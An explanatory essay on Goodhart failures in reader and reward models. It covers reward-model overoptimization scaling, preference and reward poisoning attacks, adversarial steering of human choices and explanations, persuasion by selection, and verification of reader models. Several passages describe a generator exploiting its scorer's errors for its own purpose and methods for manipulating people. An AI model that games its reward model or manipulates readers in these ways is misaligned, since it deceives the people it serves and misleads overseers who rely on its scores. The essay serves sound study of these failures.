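The agent could be the text generator itself, if it represents the reader model's errors and uses them for a purpose of its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce flawed text that scores highly without this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term "adversarial Goodhart" only for a language model that actively manipulates its score. It predicts no such effect in its own experiments because the models were too weak, and warns that the patterns it measured might not hold for more capable ones. Those models were of the GPT-3 generation, so the prediction can't be assumed to apply to current ones.

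A developer could test whether the generator represents the reader model's errors by telling it that a different reader model, with different errors, will now score its texts. A generator with only trained habits would keep producing the old exploits until someone retrained it, whereas one that represents the errors could switch exploits at once. Switching would show that the generator represents the errors, but not that it has a purpose of its own.

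Exploitation by outsiders is the more familiar case. Some outsiders write for a model they did not build, as the agency does, while others corrupt the data it learns from. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reviews such data attacks on bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose an option and learn from the reward it brings. An attacker can falsify the reward or the context in which the algorithm chooses, or replace the chosen option with another. On a news site, these attacks would correspond to fake clicks, false reader profiles and swapped headlines.

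Small amounts of false data can matter because clicks are rare. If a headline has 30 clicks from 3,000 people, 15 fake clicks raise its recorded rate from 1% to 1.5%. This attacker creates a new error in the reader model, while the agency only uses existing ones.

Readers can also exploit the model by rating strategically. Suppose a site trains its reader model on ratings from a panel, and some members find celebrity gossip hard to resist but want to see less of it. If they rate every gossip headline as dull, the model will underestimate how many clicks gossip would get. The site loses clicks, but these readers may be better off, so exploiting a reader model doesn't necessarily harm readers.

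### Whether the category is too broad

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises two objections to the adversarial category. The category seems much broader than the others, and it refers to agents while the others describe statistical relationships, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. The post largely withdraws the second objection because no single formalism seems to cover Goodhart's law. It addresses the first by suggesting some subdivisions. An incentive can have its maximum in the wrong place, or it can have the right maximum but push people the wrong way before they reach it. An agent can also falsify the reports that the incentive depends on, as when bonuses for high earnings encouraged executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, to inflate its earnings statements.

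*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) divides the failures another way, into accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. The first two need no hostile intent. Two publishers who optimize for the same readers can accidentally spoil each other's predictions, because each changes how those readers respond. In a reply to objections, Manheim argued that every multi-agent failure is at root a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

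The objection is partly right, since nobody can tell from one overrated headline whether an agent was behind it. But the category helps predict what happens after a site corrects an error in the reader model. The problem shrinks if chance selection turned up the error, whereas an agent who was using it will look for another.

On this definition, a blind search is adversarial when someone runs it to exploit the site. Without that intent, the search has no goal beyond the score, and any error it happens to find leads to a regressional, extremal or causal failure, even if the text looks deceptive. A writer trained on simulated audiences can learn to deceive without anyone intending it.

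Best-of-n sampling makes a rare garbled text that exploits the reader model at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This limit gives no protection against someone who knows the text, because they can submit it every time without sampling from that distribution.

### Exploits that fool only the model

Exploits also differ in whether they affect only the model or real readers too. A model-only exploit raises the predicted response but not the actual one, so testing the text on real readers exposes it. A shared exploit raises both responses but works against readers' interests, and the same test makes it look like a success.

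Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, found model-only errors by comparing language models with each other. They used nine models, from simple tables of word frequencies to GPT-2, and treated each model's probability for a sentence as its prediction of how natural people would find it. They then looked for controversial pairs of sentences, where two models disagreed about which sentence was more likely, so at least one had to be wrong. A hundred native English speakers chose the sentence they would be more likely to encounter.

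Some controversial pairs came from a search through natural sentences. For the synthetic pairs, a program started from a natural eight-word sentence and replaced one word at a time from a vocabulary of 29,157 words. It made the sentence as improbable as possible under model B while keeping it at least as probable as the original under model A. It then repeated the process with the models' roles reversed.

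| Pairs shown to people | How well the models predicted the choices |
|---|---|
| Random natural sentences | No significant differences between the nine models |
| Controversial natural sentences | GPT-2 and RoBERTa did best; six models fell significantly below the human benchmark |
| Controversial synthetic sentences | The three weakest models fell far below 50%; only GPT-2 was not significantly below the benchmark |
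| A natural sentence and an altered version that the model rated at least as likely | All nine models fell below 50% |

The human benchmark is how well the majority choice of the other participants predicted each person's choice. In controversial pairs, one model is right whenever the other is wrong, so some models were bound to score below 50%. The last row is more informative because every model failed there. GPT-2 gave "We either wish for it or ourselves do" a slightly higher probability than "I always cover for him and make excuses," but all ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence. When the program altered sentences so that GPT-2 accepted them but the simplest model, a table of two-word sequences, rejected them, people preferred the altered version in only 22 of 100 pairs.

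A weak second model can therefore expose errors in a much stronger one, at least if the search did not also optimize for the weak model's score. But it cannot expose errors that both models share. People usually agreed when a model gave an altered sentence a low score, so low scores were more trustworthy than high ones.

Accuracy on ordinary sentences did not reveal these failures. Golan and colleagues compared two ways of calculating a sentence's probability from the same model. On random natural sentences, the older formula was at least as accurate as the new one. But a search found that the older formula, applied to RoBERTa, gave "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" a much higher probability than "In most other high priority packages were affected." All 30 people who saw the pair chose the second sentence.

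The experiment shows what an attacker could find, though it is not itself a case of adversarial Goodhart because it had no attacker. All its sentences were short, its models are far weaker than current ones, and judging a sentence natural is different from clicking on it.

Research on images suggests that such errors carry over only weakly to people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. Alterations that changed a network's classification shifted people's choices by about 3 to 7 percentage points. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, asked people to choose among four plausible labels for abstract images that a network had classified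 with more than 99% confidence. People picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Exploits that also work on people

An attacker who wants to influence people needs an accurate reader model. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built attacks that influence people's choices in three simple tasks. Using records of people doing each task under ordinary conditions, they trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict each choice from what had happened before. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer it, because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

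In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. In the second, people pressed a key for common shapes and didn't press it for rare ones, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. In the third, people received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and decided how much to invest with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner, played by the adversary, decided how much to return.

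| Task | People behind the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a square | 484 | 157 | People chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for equal choice |
| Holding back for rare shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing, with an adversary trained to earn the most | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner making random repayments |
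| Investing, with an adversary trained to equalize earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments |

In the first task, the adversary tended to assign rewards to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so people missed many of the other square's rewards. In the investment task, the adversary optimized for money returned a lot at first to build trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

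The predictions held up well. The adversary steered the fitted network to the target 76.4% of the time, and people moved about three-quarters as far from 50% as this predicted. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of participants may explain some of the shortfall. They also warn that an adversary can push the network into situations missing from its training data, and they kept the network small to limit this risk.

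The attack depended on knowing how people learn. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the network fitted to people only 58.1% of the time. A more accurate reader model therefore makes this kind of exploit more effective, even though exploits that work only on the model become harder to find.

None of these tasks involved persuasive text. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by Li and Yin (2024), comes closer because it altered information people read before making a decision. Participants judged a person's income, a defendant's risk of reoffending, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation with scores for how much each feature of the case had contributed to that recommendation.

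Li and Yin trained a small network on the decisions of 272 participants to predict what people would decide from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then adjusted the scores in each explanation to make a chosen decision more likely, while ensuring that the explanation still supported the AI's recommendation. They did not need access to the AI system.

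One set of altered explanations was meant to make people treat two groups differently, such as men and women in the income task. People's decisions became significantly less fair on one of two measures in three tasks, with weaker evidence of the same effect in the toxicity task. Another set was meant to get people to follow the AI only when it was probably right. This improved accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

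Participants rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as ordinary ones. This suggests they noticed nothing odd, though the ratings don't directly test whether they suspected tampering. The network's accuracy was modest, so an attacker may not need a very accurate model of people.

A shared exploit is a Goodhart effect if the site's goal is the reader's interest and clicks are only a proxy for it. If the goal is clicks themselves, there is no Goodhart effect, because the predicted and actual responses rise together. Keeping a site's reader model secret does little to prevent such exploits. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model for the first task to data that other researchers had published, and it worked on new people. Li and Yin argue for protecting records of how people interact with AI systems, since anyone who has them can train such a model.

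George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, propose a way to detect this kind of steering. They re-analysed reward schedules for the tasks with squares and shapes, using recurrent networks with only four internal units, which are simple enough to show where a person's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening. For one repeated choice that brought no reward, this point moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary, so the preference reversed. They conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of learning, not just individual choices. An auditor could fit such a network to each user's records and flag anyone whose settling point moves outside the normal range.

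They also report that a person's initial settling point predicts how susceptible that person is (correlation −0.60, slope −0.86). But if susceptibility means the change from the starting point, a slope close to −1 would appear even if people's final levels were unrelated to where they began. An auditor would also have to rule out innocent reasons for a shift, such as a redesigned site.

### Adversarial training

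The usual defence against model-only exploits is adversarial training. A developer searches for texts that the reader model overrates, collects real readers' responses to them, retrains the model with those responses added to its data, and repeats the search on the new model. Collecting new reader data is also the remedy for extremal Goodhart, but here the developer looks for texts as an attacker would.

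The repaired model resists the attacks the developer tried, and perhaps similar ones. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) measured this with learners that repeatedly choose between options while an attacker falsifies some of the rewards. An adaptive attacker adjusts to what the learner does. The table gives the average regret, the reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best option.

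| Learner's training | No attack | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 12.1 | 22.2 | 60.2 |
| Against non-adaptive attacks | 11.8 | 14.1 | 44.6 |
| Against adaptive attacks | 16.7 | 19.6 | 21.5 |

Training against non-adaptive attacks protected well against those attacks, but much less against adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attacks helped with both, but worsened results when there was no attack. The figures for adaptive attacks on the first two learners are uncertain by about 18 either way.

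Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one exploit that the developer missed. Suppose a reader model has 1,000 exploits, and each round of testing has an independent 50% chance of finding and repairing each one that remains. About 31 are left after five rounds, and after ten there is still a 62% chance that at least one is left. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the developer's search can find every exploit and that repairs create no new ones. Only a proof that covers every permitted text could rule out exploits nobody has tried.

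*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that, for any image classifier, a small change can alter the classification of nearly every image in all categories but one. For an image of n by n pixels, the size of this change (measured as Euclidean distance) grows at most in proportion to √n, while the distance between two random images grows in proportion to n. The result does not carry over directly to text. Golan and colleagues point out that readers can see every changed word, so text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel.

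Adversarial training may also change which exploits remain. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used image networks trained to resist small alterations to design larger ones, which were still much smaller than the usual difference between two natural images. These larger alterations changed about 90% of people's answers about what a picture showed, while alterations of the same size designed with ordinary networks had little effect. If reader models behave similarly, removing the errors that fool only the model would make it a better tool for influencing readers. No experiment described here has tested this with text.

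Adversarial training doesn't fix an exploit that works on both the reader model and real readers, because the model's prediction is correct. If a misleading headline attracts clicks, adding those clicks to the training data confirms its high score. To stop favoring such headlines, the site would have to change what it optimizes. In the investment task, Dezfouli and colleagues used the same model of people for both adversaries and changed only the objective, so that one took as much money as it could and the other shared it equally.

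## Which failure dominates as optimization grows stronger

To see which failure matters most, researchers have to raise the predicted response in steps and measure the actual response at each step. This takes so many human judgments that the first systematic measurements used a model as the judge instead of people.

### Two curves from OpenAI

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made these measurements at OpenAI in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to compare pairs of answers to users' requests, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one. The small model's score corresponds to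 the predicted response and the gold score to the actual one.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gain R over unoptimized answers:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the gain builds up, and β how quickly it wears away. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

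Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. It returns to zero only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion candidates, so a site that draws too many wastes computation and loses part of its gain, but it will not end up worse off than when it started.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL whether the writer was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters or one with 6 billion, though the larger model gained less from optimization.

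### When extremal loss overtakes regressional loss

If errors are normal and independent of quality, the actual gain is a fixed fraction of the predicted gain under the shrinkage formula, so the actual response never falls. In the experiments, the predicted response eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the predicted response's slope and α to regressional Goodhart.

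"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. It predicts that causal Goodhart will look like the regressional kind on its reward curves and that adversarial effects will not appear.

With this reading, we can calculate which loss is larger. Suppose the predicted response in the example rises by 1.4 for each unit of d. Then the regressional loss is 0.4d and the extremal loss is 0.2d².

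| n | Predicted gain | Regressional loss | Extremal loss | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 4.43 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.16 |

The extremal loss overtakes the regressional one at about 150 candidates, but the actual response keeps rising until about 1,400. A site that waits for clicks to fall will therefore notice the problem late. (The slope of 1.4 is invented, and Gao and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the predicted response under best-of-n only loosely.)

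The split is an interpretation, since the curves show only the total loss. If the errors depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues suspect they do here, they could also bend the curve downwards, even if every answer resembled the training data.

The split also affects the choice of remedy. Suppose a developer divides reinforcement learning into k equal stages and retrains the reward model on fresh judgments between them. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that

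R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 3, one stage gives a gain of 1.7 and four stages give 3.3. Retraining reduces the loss from β but doesn't change α, so the regressional loss stays the same.

### Why KL does not compare methods

KL can rank the optimization strength of different values of n, or of different stages in one training run, but not of different methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and its KL was also higher by the time the gain disappeared. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the writer produced by the previous step, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

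Some of this KL may be unrelated to the score. Suppose training leads a writer to open every headline with a phrase it used to produce once in a thousand headlines, and that neither the reader model nor real readers respond to the phrase. This change adds 6.9 nats of KL, more than choosing the best of 1,400 headlines does.

The constants do not carry over between methods either. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at about 3,000 nats, while the formula for best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats.

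The predicted score is a better scale than KL divergence for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against predicted scores, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

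### How the peak depends on reader data

Gao and colleagues found that more training data raised the gold score, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that in a simplified model

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the actual response, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that a given text suits the task at hand.

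The formula combines two limits. First, shifting a normal distribution by a given KL can raise its average by at most σ√(2 · KL), even with perfect knowledge of which texts are best. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts and, in this model, provide no information about any others, so the writer can do no better than to pick the best suitable text among those 2M.

If p is 1, a thousand comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and optimizing beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise this maximum. A million comparisons support a gain of at most 5.4σ, and the corresponding threshold is 14.5 nats. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 38%.

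Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score for each under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. The square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and still about 95% or more when random noise had flipped a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

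This work changes the practical advice more than the diagnosis. A site with more reader data can optimize further, with a KL limit that grows roughly as ln M. But the theory treats each text's quality as independent of the others', so it contains no learned feature that could mislead outside the training data. It explains how high the peak can be, but not why the response falls afterwards. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), a theoretical analysis, cites a proof that best-of-n over-optimizes at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed.

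### Raising the strength with human judges

In an earlier OpenAI experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labelers to compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train summarizers against that model, varying the KL penalty to change the strength of optimization, and asked labelers to judge the results.

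Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization but less as optimization grew stronger, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. So the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves also happens with human judges.

Independent normal errors alone can't explain the negative correlation. Independent heavy-tailed errors could explain a return to the starting level, but a fall below that level would suggest extremal Goodhart or another error that depends on the text.

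The labelers differed from ordinary readers because Stiennon and colleagues had trained them to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, were also small by current standards.

At the strength the researchers chose for their main results, optimization worked well. Labelers preferred the smaller optimized model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. The optimized summaries were longer, which explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation.

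### Light optimization with real audiences

El and Zou's sales experiment used weak optimization. A writer that exactly reproduced the winners of its best-of-2 selection would be at most 0.2 nats from where it started. Simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches 55.9% of the time and real people preferred them 56.2% of the time, so the real gain was close to the predicted one.

The match is uncertain because the experiment was small. El and Zou had 38 valid respondents judge pitches for 49 products. Even if all 925 choices were independent, the real figure could be about three percentage points higher or lower. The margin is probably wider, since choices by the same person or about the same product are probably correlated. A real gain of only half the predicted one would be roughly consistent with the data, so the experiment cannot rule out a sizeable regressional loss.

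Deception did not consistently rise with approval. Misrepresentation rose only slightly in the pitches that people judged, which came from a Llama model. Pitches from a second model, Qwen, barely improved with simulated customers (50.5%), yet misrepresentation in them rose from 0.91% to 1.27%. On social media, the Llama model's posts became slightly more popular with simulated readers but contained less disinformation.

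When El and Zou replaced the simulated audience's biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populist language still increased. Disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The disinformation check was crude because it flagged any number missing from the source.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used somewhat stronger selection. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. A chatbot then argued for a political position with UK adults, and at each turn it sent the reply that this reader model predicted would be most persuasive out of 12 or 20 candidates. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation.

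With open Llama models, choosing replies this way moved opinions 2.32 percentage points further than the chatbot's ordinary replies did. With models that developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, the average improvement was only 0.63 points, and one of the two studies found none. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reader model less to choose from. Regressional Goodhart is also stronger when the candidates are this similar.

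Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points. False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not make it more persuasive. The selected replies contained more factual claims of every kind, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. Fine-tuning the same models on persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points, without a significant gain in persuasion.

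In both experiments, the actual response rose along with the predicted one. The clearest harm was to the reader's interests, and that harm can occur without any of the four mechanisms.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment also illustrates the trouble with KL. Choosing one of 12 replies adds at most 1.6 nats, so seven turns, the average length of a conversation, add at most about 11. A single choice among whole conversations would need about 160,000 candidates to reach the same KL. The example curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 is well past its peak at 11 nats, but people's opinions in this experiment still moved further with selection than without it.

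### Reinforcement learning against simulated users

Reinforcement learning has produced a much larger gap between simulated and real gains. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation, and training continued until the scores stopped improving.

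The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a writing task with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

| Test | Before training | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing user (out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fine-tuned user (out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Share of people's choices against the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

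Training with the role-playing user raised the simulated score by 20 points, but people liked the result no better than the untrained assistant. In tests with the fine-tuned user, the gain was 12 points, which was closer to people's judgment but still too high. The two simulated users may share errors, and the same language models did the scoring in both tests.

When Suh and colleagues trained assistants with larger language models playing the user, the assistants did not improve significantly on a benchmark of real requests. Larger models fine-tuned to simulate the user helped. The trained assistant beat the untrained one in 67.9% of cases when the simulated user had 7 billion parameters, and in 75.0% when it had 32 billion.

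Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference between simulated and real conversations, and a related comparison supports this. They took an assistant trained with a role-playing user whose opening messages came from real people, and tested it with the fine-tuned user. With each turn, the conversation became less like those in its training, and it fell further behind the better-trained assistant. When it was tested with the role-playing user it had trained with, the gap stayed small and flat.

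This pattern fits extremal Goodhart, but a simulated user that was wrong about people from the start would also produce assistants that people do not prefer. Suh and colleagues compared only finished assistants. Testing versions from earlier in training would show whether people's approval had risen and then fallen.

Meta's advertising experiment, in which reinforcement learning did raise real clicks, also tested only one optimization strength. It had safeguards that pure optimization lacks. Advertisers chose which suggested texts to use and could edit them, and Meta's delivery system favoured the versions that performed best. Jiang and colleagues found that advertisers with the optimized model created 18.5% more versions of their ads. This gave the delivery system more to choose from, which may account for part of the gain in clicks.

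### Causal error at every strength

Extremal error needs enough optimization to reach unfamiliar texts. Causal error can affect a choice between two ordinary ones. Suppose that

U = S + C

where S is a feature that changes the actual response by the same amount, and C is a cue that accompanied good responses in the training data but has no effect of its own. Among a language model's drafts, S and C vary independently, each with variance 1. The best of two drafts has a predicted response of 0.80 and an actual response of 0.40. Half of the predicted gain is missing at every n, just as with random error of the same size, and so a curve of response against n can't tell the two apart.

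The loss can grow when a program edits texts or trains a writer. A news story may support only so much real interest (S), while a cue (C) such as the word "shocking" is easy to add. If S cannot exceed 2, at least half of a predicted response of 4 must come from C, and at least 80% of a predicted response of 10. If readers also dislike seeing the cue so often, the actual response will fall, and the loss will look like extremal Goodhart.

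Some reader models have a causal error in their basic design. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write posts that spread through a simulated social network. A simulated user engages with a post if its sentiment is close enough to the user's own opinion, and the user's followers then see it. Nothing else in the text affects how far it spreads. If real people also share posts because they are funny or new, this reader model can rank the wrong post higher even when comparing only two.

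The scaling experiments probably understate causal error. Their gold models scored only the text, so topic popularity, time of day and earlier ranking decisions could not distort the labels as they can in a click log. A gold model's scores for a style also don't fall with repeated exposure, as a human reader's might. Gao and colleagues raise the related concern that reward models resemble one another, so a small one may share errors with the gold model that people would not make.

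### Four strengths compared

Each row of the table lists the failure most likely to cause the largest gap between predicted and actual response. If the reader model learned from confounded data, causal error could cause the largest gap in any row instead.

| Optimization strength | Likely dominant failure | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few texts | Regressional | The mathematics of selection; real gains in tests by El and Zou and Hackenburg and colleagues, though neither measured the regressional loss | Moderate |
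| Choosing among thousands | Regressional at first, then extremal | Curves from Gao and colleagues, with a model in place of people; Aouad and colleagues show that the peak depends on the amount of data | Moderate for the order, low for the crossover point |
| Reinforcement learning | Extremal | Human approval fell under strong optimization in Stiennon and colleagues; simulated gains disappeared with people in Suh and colleagues | High that the response can fall, moderate that extremal error is the main cause |
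| A generator that models the reader model | Adversarial | A warning from Gao and colleagues that their curves may then break down; the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to steer people's choices | Low |

The last row departs from the progression in the first three because a generator that already knows an exploit can use it in its next text, with no search and very little KL divergence. Measuring a curve on weaker generators may therefore not be enough to predict this failure. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary to steer people, so their results don't show how often a generator would start doing so without such training.

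## What a verifier's guarantee about a reader model would say

A proof that covers every permitted text would hold for any of those texts a generator produced, even if the generator had already learned an exploit. Research on guaranteed safe AI aims for such proofs, but what they establish about real readers depends on their reader model.

### The three parts in a leaflet assistant

Suppose a company has an AI assistant write its medicine leaflets and requires that the share of readers who come to believe a wrong dose be at most 1%. The predicted response U is the reader model's estimate of that share, and the actual response V is the true share. Lower is better here, so the danger is that the reader model underestimates V.

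Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part of their framework by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Part | Options, from weak to strong | In the leaflet example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator; causal models that experts have fully audited; models proved to follow from the laws of physics | The reader model, plus facts about the medicine and the people who take it |
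| Safety specification | Human judges' impressions; hand-written rules for limited properties; a complete account of what people want | At most 1% of readers believe a wrong dose |
| Verifier | Standard tests; automated searches for failures; a proven upper limit on the probability of failure | A procedure that checks leaflets against the 1% limit |

A neural network trained on readers' responses is a black-box simulator, one level above having no world model. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues accept only the top three of their eleven verifier levels, and even at the lowest of those three, the verifier must be able to calculate how much it has not yet covered.

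They also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of caution. Readers' beliefs about a dose depend on more than the leaflet. A pharmacist may have told them something else, or they may remember the dose of an older, weaker tablet. A cautious reader model would therefore predict at least as many mistaken readers as there will be.

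The specification can fail even if the reader model is perfect. A leaflet that prints the dose in huge type and omits the side effects would meet the 1% limit but would not serve the reader's interest. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law also applies to specifications that use a measurable stand-in for harm.

### Scoring each leaflet before release

The simplest check is to run the reader model on each finished leaflet and release it only if U is at most 1%. This takes little compute and works with a reader model of any size. But if the assistant keeps writing until a leaflet passes, it is optimizing against the check.

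A fixed limit is a milder target than "as low as possible" because the assistant can stop once it meets the limit. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. How much selection remains depends on how many drafts meet the limit.

Suppose that one draft in a thousand is confusing but passes because the reader model fails to detect the problem. For a simple medicine, 90% of drafts may be clear and pass, so about one released leaflet in 900 is confusing. For a medicine whose dose depends on age, weight and kidney function, perhaps only one draft in a thousand is clear and passes. Half of the released leaflets would then be confusing, although the reader model and its error rate are the same.

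Training the assistant to pass the check could make this worse. If confusing leaflets that pass are easier to write than clear ones, the assistant may learn to write those almost every time.

### Proving the limit for every leaflet in a set

The alternative is to define a set of permitted leaflets and prove that U is at most 1% for all of them. No search within the set could then find a leaflet with U above 1%.

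A computer can score every member of a small set. A template with ten gaps and five approved phrases for each gap allows about 9.8 million leaflets. At a thousand leaflets a second, scoring them all takes less than three hours. With twenty gaps there are about 95 trillion leaflets, and scoring them at the same rate would take about 3,000 years.

Neural-network verification avoids scoring each case by calculating limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Take a tiny reader model with two inputs, a and b, which measure how strongly the leaflet emphasizes the adult dose and the child dose on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicts confusion when the two differ:

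U = 0.6 · max(0, a − b) + 0.6 · max(0, b − a), in percent

The true maximum is 0.6%. A verifier that maximizes each term separately gets 1.2%, because it ignores that the two terms can't both be large. This upper bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the range of a in two.

| Range of a (b runs from 0 to 1) | Largest first term | Largest second term | Upper limit on U |
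|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9% |

Every case falls into one of the two halves, which proves that U never exceeds 0.9%. Real verifiers do the same layer by layer through a large network. They usually track sloping lines instead of fixed limits, which preserves some of the connection between terms. The strongest tools combine this with repeated splitting, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

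### Why text is hard, and what verifiers can handle

Transformers, the networks that process text, are harder to verify than simpler networks because of attention, the operation that lets each word draw information from others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard with only two tokens (words or pieces of words) if both can vary freely within a box of values. No known method solves every case of such a problem efficiently. The problem becomes tractable if the only changes allowed are specific token substitutions from a list. Ataei also tested a new way of calculating limits on every attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The limits were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from standard methods,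 but each covered only one head, not the whole model.

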